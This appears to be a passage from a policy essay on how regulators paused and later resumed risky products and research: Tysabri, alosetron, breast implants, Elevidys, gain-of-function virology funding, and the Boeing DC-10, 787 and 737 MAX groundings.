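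The FDA allowed Tysabri, Biogen's multiple sclerosis drug, back on the market in June 2006, after its advisers heard from patients and voted unanimously for its return. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to register. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse used a checklist to ask about new neurological symptoms. Biogen also agreed to follow about 5,000 patients for five years.

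One condition targeted a suspected cause that turned out not to be the main one. Both of the multiple sclerosis patients had also been taking interferon, which affects the immune system, so under the new label doctors were to prescribe natalizumab alone. In July 2008 the makers reported PML in patients who had taken it alone. By the end of February 2012, 212 of about 99,600 patients worldwide had confirmed PML, or roughly two per 1,000, and 46 of the 212 had died. The rate was double the early estimate, largely because the risk grows after two years of treatment and few people in the original trials had taken the drug that long.

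Researchers learned to sort natalizumab patients by their risk of PML. They tested stored blood from 54 patients who later developed PML and found antibodies to the JC virus in every sample. People without antibodies had a risk of at most 0.09 per 1,000. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for people who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and were in their third or fourth year on natalizumab. The FDA cleared a commercial antibody test in January 2012. Doctors could then keep low-risk patients on the drug and move many others to alternatives, which was more useful than giving everyone the same warning.

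The test probably reduced cases of PML, though more slowly than one might expect. In a French study of about 6,300 patients, the PML rate rose by about 45 percent a year until 2013 and then fell by 23 percent a year until 2016. By then neurologists could also offer other new drugs, which may explain part of the decline. A patient without antibodies can still catch the virus later and so needs regular retesting.

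Patients had an even bigger role in the return of alosetron, a drug for women with irritable bowel syndrome and diarrhoea. Glaxo Wellcome withdrew it in November 2000, nine months after its approval, because some patients had developed severe constipation or ischaemic colitis (bowel damage from a lack of blood), and a few had died. The disease is not fatal, but patients wrote to the FDA that they could hardly leave home without the drug. In June 2002 the agency let it return at a lower starting dose, only for women with severe symptoms whom other treatments had failed. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement about the risks. A later review found about one case of ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patient-years. Far fewer people took alosetron after its return, which is probably the main way the restrictions reduced the total harm.

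### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons began using silicone gel breast implants in the 1960s, before the FDA had the power to approve medical devices. When the agency asked makers for proof of safety in 1991, it found their evidence inadequate. Women had reported ruptures, hardened breasts and autoimmune diseases. In January 1992, FDA commissioner David Kessler asked makers to stop selling the implants and surgeons to stop using them. In April the agency allowed them again in clinical studies, mainly for women who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery. Implants filled with salt water stayed on sale.

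The halt on silicone breast implants for most cosmetic patients lasted 14 years. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine panel found no convincing evidence that the implants caused autoimmune disease, though it confirmed that ruptures and repeat operations were common. In November 2006 the FDA approved implants from two makers, Allergan and Mentor, each of which had followed no more than about 1,000 women for three or four years. Those studies could measure common problems like ruptures but not rare diseases. The FDA required each company to follow about 40,000 women for ten years as a condition of approval.

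A study of that size would have been very informative if the women had stayed in it. Suppose one woman in 10,000 develops a certain disease each year. Among 40,000 women, researchers would expect 40 cases in a decade, enough to notice if implants doubled the rate. If only a fifth of the women stayed, researchers would expect eight cases, and a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance.

In 2011 the FDA reported that Allergan had data on about 60 percent of the women in its study after two years, and Mentor had data on 21 percent after three. Healthy women had little reason to fill in a long questionnaire every year. The companies were already selling implants, so they had less reason to follow up with these women than before 2006. The FDA could have withdrawn its approval, but then the companies' poor record-keeping would have kept women from getting implants they wanted.

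Missing replies can also distort the results if ill women are more likely to respond. If 100 out of 10,000 women fall ill, and 40 percent of them return the questionnaire but only 20 percent of the others do, researchers will find 40 ill women among 2,020 replies, or 2 percent, when the true figure is 1 percent. This problem undermined a 2019 analysis of the companies' data on nearly 100,000 women, in which surgeons found that several autoimmune diseases were more common than in the general population. The FDA disagreed with their conclusions because of flaws in the data, including differences in how the companies recorded diagnoses, so the question the studies were meant to settle was still disputed after more than 12 years.

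Doctors discovered a different danger through individual case reports. In January 2011 the FDA warned that women with breast implants might have a small risk of a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in the scar tissue around the implant. By July 2019 the FDA knew of 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide. Most of the cases involved Allergan implants with a rough surface, which the company recalled at the FDA's request. In March 2019 the FDA had also sent warning letters to the implant makers Mentor and Sientra about shortcomings in their follow-up studies.

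Since October 2021, the FDA has allowed makers to sell breast implants only to surgeons and clinics that review a checklist of risks, including lymphoma, with each patient before the operation. The packaging information must also carry a boxed warning. These are modest safeguards, but the FDA could have required similar ones in 2006 without waiting for any study.

### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. They lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die young. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. The immune system can react severely to such viruses, as it did in Jesse Gelsinger's case, and the reaction to this one can injure the liver.

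The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023, for boys aged four and five. A year later it extended the approval to all patients aged four and over who could walk, even though the main trial had missed its primary goal, as Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys* reported. The FDA also gave conditional approval for patients who could no longer walk.

In June 2025, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, to patients who could not walk, after two such boys died of liver failure following treatment. A third death then became public. According to Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025), that patient was in a trial of another of its gene therapies, which was for a different muscle disease and had a different dose and manufacturing process. The company had told the FDA about the death on 3 July. The FDA gave more weight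 to the type of virus the two treatments shared than to their differences.

On 18 July the FDA stopped Sarepta's trials for that other disease and asked the company to halt all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, telling families that it had seen no new danger in patients who could walk and would keep supplying them, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025). Three days later it agreed to the halt, saying it needed a good working relationship with the agency (BioSpace, *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*).

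The refusal exposed a weakness in the FDA's position. The agency can force a drug off the market, but this can take months or even years, according to the Associated Press' *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure*. It therefore usually makes an informal request, and companies almost always comply because they need its goodwill for their other products. One analyst expected the pause to last three to six months.

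The halt ended on 28 July, when the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume Elevidys treatment for patients who could walk. The agency had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy on 7 June and concluded that Elevidys did not cause it. But his death was not one of the three that had led to the halt, and Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* pointed out that the FDA's statement did not address those three. Despite reports that it would, the FDA did not require new studies before the restart.

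Politics probably influenced the timing. Families had objected to the halt, and the FDA said it would "continue to listen to and respond to" them. Conservative commentators, including the activist Laura Loomer, had campaigned against Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies. He left the agency at the end of July (Bloomberg, *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, the government announced that he would return at the FDA's request (Cohrs Zhang, *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA*, 2025). Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, said Prasad had believed the science supported his restrictions and that pressure had overturned them (Inside Health Policy, *Prasad Leaves FDA After Sarepta Furor, Conservative Backlash*).

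Sarepta had a reasonable case, since all three patients who died of liver failure had been unable to walk. Patients who can't walk are generally older and heavier, and the dose rises with body weight, so they receive more of the virus. But the FDA knew this on 18 July as well as on 28 July. It had never said publicly what Sarepta would have to show before resuming, so it is hard to tell whether the halt was unnecessary or the restart came too soon.

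The FDA imposed lasting safeguards in November 2025. It withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk and added a boxed warning about liver failure. Under the new label, patients should have weekly liver tests for at least three months and stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months. Sarepta must follow 200 patients for at least a year in a study. If none had liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent by the 3/*n* rule, so the study will be more useful for measuring milder liver injury than for ruling out deaths.

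Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026) reported in March that Sarepta was enrolling about 25 people who could not walk in a trial of Elevidys given with sirolimus, a drug that dampens the immune system. A company executive told Muscular Dystrophy News, in *MDA 2026* (2026), that good results could allow treatment of this group to resume. Even if none of the 25 had liver failure, the true rate could still be about 12 percent. So the trial could support a restart only if patients also had clearly lower levels of liver enzymes, which rise in many more patients than become seriously ill. Sarepta planned to publish data by the end of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta's DMD gene therapy staves off disease three years after treatment*.

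Elevidys stayed on sale for patients who can walk. In July, Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that the drug's sales were falling, competitors were emerging and Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years. The FDA had let the company resume sales within days, but that did not restore demand.

### Checks before use and studies afterwards

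Sandoz could not earn money from a clozapine patient until the patient had a blood test, while Mentor was paid for an implant years before its ten-year implant study was due to finish. This difference in timing probably explains much of the gap between 97 percent adherence for clozapine and 21 percent follow-up for Mentor's implants. The 1955 polio vaccine rules gave makers the same kind of incentive Sandoz had, because they could not sell a batch until it had passed its tests.

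A compulsory check must target a known hazard, and it works best when a cheap test gives warning in time. In 2006 nobody could have designed a check for a lymphoma that doctors had barely noticed. Only data from many patients can reveal such a danger, or show that a check is no longer needed. The clozapine and natalizumab programmes were valuable partly because they both checked patients and collected data. Patients had to register to get the drug, so researchers knew how many people were taking it and could calculate how the risk changed over time. The implant makers, by contrast, had to persuade women to stay in a study that offered them nothing.

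Compulsory checks also burden people who would never have been harmed, which is easy to overlook because a registry includes only patients who get the drug. The FDA took decades to address this burden for clozapine. It heard complaints about Elevidys at once because families were organised and had the company's support. People with severe schizophrenia rarely have that kind of influence, which may be one reason the restrictions on clozapine lasted so long.

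Safeguards are also easier to enforce when patients need the product repeatedly. Clozapine patients come back for more tablets and natalizumab patients for another infusion, so each visit gives someone a chance to withhold the drug. Elevidys is given only once, so if a boy's family misses his weekly liver tests afterward, there is no later dose to withhold. For one-time treatments and implants, regulators have to put pressure on the seller instead. They could allow a company to treat new patients only as long as it keeps track of a set share of the earlier ones. Mentor would have had a much stronger reason to find the women it had lost track of if its sales had depended on it.

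## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: pauses since 2012

Virologists sometimes alter a virus so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects a new species. Most people call this gain-of-function research. Its aims are to learn which natural changes should worry health officials and to develop vaccines and drugs. Bird flu researchers voluntarily stopped some of it in January 2012 and resumed a year later. The US government stopped funding much of it from October 2014 to December 2017. It did so again in May 2025, under an order that apparently still applied in late November 2026. Officials made the written rules much broader, but there is little evidence that laboratories became safer.

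### What counts as a gain

The term "gain of function" came out of policy debates and is not strictly scientific, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Taken literally, it would cover a lot of harmless genetic engineering, such as modifying bacteria to make insulin. Anyone who wants to pause only the dangerous research has to specify which organisms and changes count, and how likely a dangerous result must seem beforehand for the pause to apply.

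Rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous also need to specify which strain the modified pathogen is compared with. In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the Covid virus. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice they infected, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. The university said the work was not gain-of-function research and had not needed federal approval. Officials at the NIH, which had paid for some of the group's tools, thought the university should have consulted them first.

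### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed around half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Fouchier's group engineered a few mutations into it and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel between cages. Kawaoka's group put a mutated H5N1 surface protein onto a human flu virus.

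None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, so it may have been less deadly than many people feared. But nobody could ethically test it on humans, so there was no equivalent of the mouse experiments that had helped settle the argument over recombinant DNA.

People argued at first about whether to publish. The government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, unanimously recommended leaving out the exact mutations because a terrorist might copy them. It then reversed itself, and both papers appeared in 2012. According to The New Atlantis, the leaders of the NIH, which had funded the work, supported publication, while David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, thought the risk too high.

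In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, modeled on Asilomar. The halt lasted a year. They wanted to give governments time to set conditions for the work, so the restart depended on official decisions rather than on any finding about the virus. When they ended the halt in January 2013, they said laboratories should resume only in countries that had made those decisions. The United States had not, so American laboratories and foreign ones with American grants had to wait while others could resume. The US government published its new policies in late February, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

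### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. The agency also discovered that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could be trusted with such work.

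On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause such work voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects. Over the next three years the NIH exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

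The MERS exemptions show how a definition can cover research it wasn't meant to restrict. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers adapt the virus until it makes mice ill, then use the mice to test vaccines and drugs. The pause covered these projects because the adapted virus was more harmful to a mammal, even though it might be no more dangerous to people.

The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and in 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, published a review framework in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The framework applied to experiments that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It exempted surveillance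 and vaccine development. The agency paying for a project decided whether to refer it to a departmental panel, whose members the department did not name.

By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects. Two were flu projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, which the department approved without an announcement. The public learned of the approvals when *Science* reported them in February 2019. The panel saw only the projects that funders chose to send it, whereas the panel that checked American nuclear tests after Baneberry saw the plan for every test.

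### What the framework missed

There may have been only three reviews in five years because few such experiments took place, but a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, suggests that funders also referred too few experiments for review. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016, the NIH decided that the funding pause then in force did not cover these experiments, because it did not expect them to produce a more dangerous virus. As a precaution, it told the researchers to stop and report if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

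In a later experiment, mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. The NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately, but EcoHealth disputed that. The bat viruses in these studies were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic. The case still raises serious concerns about the framework, because the NIH had recognised a possible danger, kept the project away from the review panel, and relied on the grant holder to tell it if something went wrong.

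In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies could fail to refer risky projects. The same month, the biosecurity board judged that the framework covered too few pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) had reported in The New York Times that the board's draft recommendations proposed reviewing work on pathogens with lower fatality rates. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but caused enormous harm because it spread so widely. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

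The White House adopted many of these ideas in May 2024. The new policy merged the 2017 framework with older rules on research that terrorists might misuse, and replaced the term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). But COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and places substantial new burdens on researchers.

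The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had criticised government policy for years, gave the new version an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

### The 2025 order and its replacement policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. Agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

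The White House science office had 120 days to revise the rules, as Roic AI's *Trump executive order halts funding for high risk pathogen research* (2025) noted. That period ended in early September 2025, but the office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The executive order had also given it 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal money, but in July 2026 the government was still promising that a working group would explore the matter.

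The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers every kind of biological agent and lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, or recreating one that has died out. The government will not fund an experiment that is meant to produce one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the experiment could also seriously harm society. If the experiment only "could potentially" have such an outcome, the government may fund it after a review.

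| Policy | Research it covered | Who applied the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of 2014 | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS more harmful or transmissible in mammals | The funding agency |
| Framework of 2017 | Work expected to involve an enhanced pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | The funding agency, then a departmental panel for projects it referred |
| Policy of 2024 | A wider range of pathogens, toxins and experiments | Researchers and their institutions, then the funding agency |
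| Policy of 2026 | Any biological agent, with seven outcomes that could seriously harm society | Researchers and their institutions, then the funding agency and a single review board |

It is hard to agree with ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, that this is "a single, clear standard". Two competent virologists could easily disagree about whether an experiment has a substantial risk of a bad outcome or only a potential one, and that judgement determines whether the experiment is banned or reviewed. A footnote adds that researchers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which seems out of place in a flat prohibition. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

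Tuberculosis researchers, for example, often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so a laboratory escape would be unlikely to start a sudden epidemic. Permission for such a project depends almost entirely on how someone interprets the phrase "significant negative societal consequences".

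### Waiting for guidance

The 40 projects stay paused until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review board. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that the board was due within 90 days, by 18 October, and the guidance within 120, by 17 November. Another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still showed no NIH guidance and advised institutions to keep watching for it, so the NIH had probably missed the 17 November date.

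This restart condition is unusual because the people whose work has stopped can do nothing to meet it. De Havilland could redesign the Comet's windows, and Genentech could avoid the strictest DNA rules by building an artificial gene. But if officials have flagged a tuberculosis researcher's project, the researcher can only wait for the government to finish its paperwork, however safe the laboratory is.

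### What virologists fear

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said the 2026 policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Huxiu reported that the immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

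Her claim about motive is hard to check, but the penalties will likely deter some research that is allowed. Researchers must state in writing whether their project might count as dangerous, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they answer falsely. A cautious scientist may well drop a useful experiment just because it resembles a banned one.

Surveillance has also been limited. In October 2026 the NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wild animals. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

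The virologists' best evidence against pauses is still the one in 2014, because the NIH later exempted almost half of the projects it had stopped. It is much harder to name a vaccine or drug that reached patients late because of a pause. The benefit of the ferret experiments is also uncertain. They gave surveillance teams a list of mutations to look for in wild bird flu, but the same mutation can have a different effect in another strain.

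### What critics fear

In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated how likely a laboratory working with a virulent, transmissible flu virus was to start a pandemic. High-containment laboratories in the United States had recorded about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. In models, a worker infected with such a flu started an uncontrolled outbreak between 5 and 60 percent of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory. If a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people, even the lower risk implies thousands of expected deaths per laboratory each year.

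However, none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and Fouchier argued that vaccines, antiviral drugs and better equipment made his laboratory far safer. His estimate was many orders of magnitude lower. Neither side had good data on accidents in laboratories like his, and the later pauses did not produce such data.

The critics' complaints about self-review and secrecy are better supported, because the EcoHealth grant and the unannounced flu approvals are documented examples. The 2026 policy addresses some of these complaints. The new board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations and name its members, who may not have conflicts of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that their own researchers declared harmless.

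But the policy sets no minimum number of audits, and researchers still judge their own work first. The funding agencies set up the board, and government officials can sit on it. Each institution must also form a review committee. The policy encourages the committee to include local residents but, unlike the rules for biosafety committees, does not require any outside members.

### Inside the laboratory

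Most of these policies determined what the government would pay for. Separate biosafety rules on airflow, protective suits and accident reports changed much less. One of the few well-documented incidents happened in Kawaoka's laboratory, after the department's panel had approved its research. In December 2019 a trainee's air hose came loose during work with ferrets and an engineered bird flu virus. The university decided that there had been no exposure and soon ended the trainee's quarantine, but it did not tell the NIH for about two months. Nobody fell ill, but a panel's approval is a weaker safeguard if the funder doesn't hear promptly about a possible exposure.

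A draft biosafety policy that NIH proposed in August 2026 might do more for daily laboratory practice than the ban. It would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines and cover all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The current guidelines apply to altered genetic material, so they don't cover laboratories that grow only natural viruses, although other federal rules cover the most dangerous of these viruses. Institutions would have to report any confirmed or potential laboratory infection, any release that might endanger the community and any incident at the two highest containment levels, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). These reports could eventually supply the accident data that Lipsitch and Fouchier lacked. NIH stopped taking comments on 19 October and had not adopted the policy by late November.

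### Other countries and other funders

Nobody has a good count of how much research moved elsewhere during the pauses. The bird flu halt of 2012 made such moves possible, because laboratories without American money could restart first. The Wuhan collaboration is weaker evidence of a move, since EcoHealth's grant began several months before the 2014 pause. It mainly shows that the United States was already paying for such work abroad.

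The rules still leave a large gap for privately funded research. An American laboratory that receives no federal funds can ignore the 2026 policy, although the government warns that doing so may affect its chances of getting them later. An institution that does take federal money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work each year, so officials would at least learn about an experiment like Boston University's.

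The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". This keeps American money out of laboratories that American officials don't trust, but removes the government's main way of setting conditions there. That influence was already limited. After the pandemic started, the NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks from work the agency had funded, and never received them.

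## The Boeing 737 MAX: two groundings and what followed

In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA had grounded a whole type of large airliner only twice between 1979 and 2018, and both aircraft flew again within about three months. The MAX returned in November 2020 with new flight-control software, and nobody has traced a crash to that software since. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts. The FAA grounded part of the fleet again and limited how many aircraft Boeing could build.

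### The DC-10 and the 787

On 25 May 1979 the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 tore off during take-off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people, two of them on the ground. American's maintenance method had cracked the pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. To save labour, the airline had been removing the engine and pylon together with a forklift, although the maker, McDonnell Douglas, advised taking the engine off first.

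The FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate on 6 June and restored it 37 days later, after concluding that the pylon was sound if airlines maintained it properly. Airlines had to inspect their pylons repeatedly and stop removing the engine and pylon as one unit. The lost engine had also powered the captain's stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column when the wings are about to lose lift. A stick shaker for the co-pilot was optional, and American had not bought one. The FAA later made it compulsory. No DC-10 is known to have crashed for the same reason again.

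In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another battery failure forced a 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the model. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the two batteries failed.

Investigators never established why the battery cells short-circuited. The FAA let the 787 return in April 2013 on condition that Boeing put more insulation between the cells, narrowed the charging range and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented outside the aircraft. Like the Comet's operators in March 1954, Boeing resumed without knowing the root cause, but the box would contain a fire however it started. When a cell overheated in a 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, the damage stayed inside the box.

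### A rival's new engines

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. It told airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training for the re-engined version, the 737 MAX. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

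The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. In some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

In the first design, MCAS acted only when it detected both a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and an unusually strong acceleration. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to slower flight, dropped the acceleration signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it, and it could act again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken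 more than ten in a simulator.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) acknowledges that one of the two angle-of-attack sensors malfunctioned in both crashes. The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off a runaway tail motor and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and most other countries had done the same by the time the United States did on 13 March.

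### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates some of the checks to manufacturers. In 2009 it introduced its current system for this, Organization Designation Authorization, partly to ease its workload, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Boeing employs the people in its authorised unit, but they act for the FAA when they inspect an aircraft or sign its certificate. Boeing is supposed to give them enough time and authority to do this without pressure from colleagues.

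There is a good case for this arrangement, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could. The FAA can then concentrate on what is new or dangerous, but only if it knows what that is. It left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing, and many FAA engineers did not learn that the software had become four times as powerful. In October 2019 an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge.

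### The conditions of November 2020

Boeing spent much of 2019 predicting an early return. That December the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, told the company that its timetable was unrealistic and that the agency would take as long as it needed. The FAA finally lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, under an order with several conditions:

- MCAS had to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed by more than 5.5 degrees. It could act only once each time the angle rose too high, and pilots had to be able to overcome it by pulling on the control column.
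- Boeing had to separate two bundles of wires leading to the tail motor, because a short circuit between them could have moved the tail. This had not caused either crash, but engineers had found it during the review.
- Pilots had to train in a simulator and learn revised checklists.
- Airlines had to test the sensors on every stored aircraft and fly it without passengers first.

The order also addressed an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert had not worked on most aircraft, and Boeing had known this since 2017.

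These conditions were much stricter than those for the Comet in 1954, because they removed the known cause and covered a fault that had not yet hurt anyone. Foreign regulators did their own reviews instead of accepting the FAA's. Canada wanted pilots to be able to silence a stick shaker that had gone off by mistake, since the noise and vibration made the aircraft harder to fly. European officials got Boeing to promise to develop a further check on the two sensors after the aircraft returned to service.

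None of the conditions concerned how well Boeing built its aircraft. The closest thing to such a condition was the FAA's decision in November 2019 to issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself, instead of letting Boeing do it.

### The 2020 law and the 2022 waiver

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that could move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. It gave the FAA the power to approve each manufacturer's employee who would act on the agency's behalf, and to fine managers who interfered with those employees. It also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, under which a company looks for hazards and reduces them before they cause an accident.

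Boeing had already promised the FAA such a system in a 2015 settlement. The FAA published its general rule in April 2024, and manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

Another part of the law barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new airliner without a system to rank cockpit warnings and show the crew what to do first. Newer airliners have such systems, and in both crashes the pilots had faced several warnings at once. Boeing expected the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, to be certified before the deadline, but both were late. It argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer if all the cockpits worked alike, and suggested it might cancel the MAX 10.

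Congress waived the deadline for both versions in December 2022, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. In return, Congress required two improvements to every MAX: an additional check on the angle-of-attack sensors and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) states that new aircraft must have the improvements from one year after the MAX 10's certification, and that no MAX may fly without them from three years after it.

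The additional check uses software to test whether a sensor is behaving as it should. The sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose, should swing up briefly as the aircraft leaves the ground. If it doesn't, the software rejects its data and shows the pilots which vane has failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flights for past sensor failures and concluded that the new software would have caught every one. This is encouraging, though a test on past failures can't cover kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

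The waiver partly weakened the safeguards, because Congress had no new evidence that the old alerting system was safer than it had thought in 2020. But aircraft already in service gained protections the original law had not given them, and Boeing's argument about pilots switching between cockpits was reasonable. The worst part of the deal was the timing, because both deadlines depended on the MAX 10 and each delay to that aircraft also postponed the improvements to all the others. Boeing (2026) announced the MAX 10's certification on 20 October 2026, so airlines have until October 2029 to finish the improvements, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash.

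### The software since 2020

Before the grounding, airlines had flown the MAX roughly half a million times and lost two aircraft to MCAS, or about four per million flights. At that rate, the chance of completing a million flights without such a crash would be about 2 percent. Airlines have flown the MAX several million times since it returned, without another MCAS crash. This is far stronger statistical evidence that the risk fell than the Space Shuttle or nuclear testing could provide.

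The MAX's safety record since its return to service doesn't show how much the new software has helped. Pilots now know that MCAS exists and have practised dealing with it, which might have prevented many crashes even with the old version. But the new version is safer because one bad sensor can no longer activate it.

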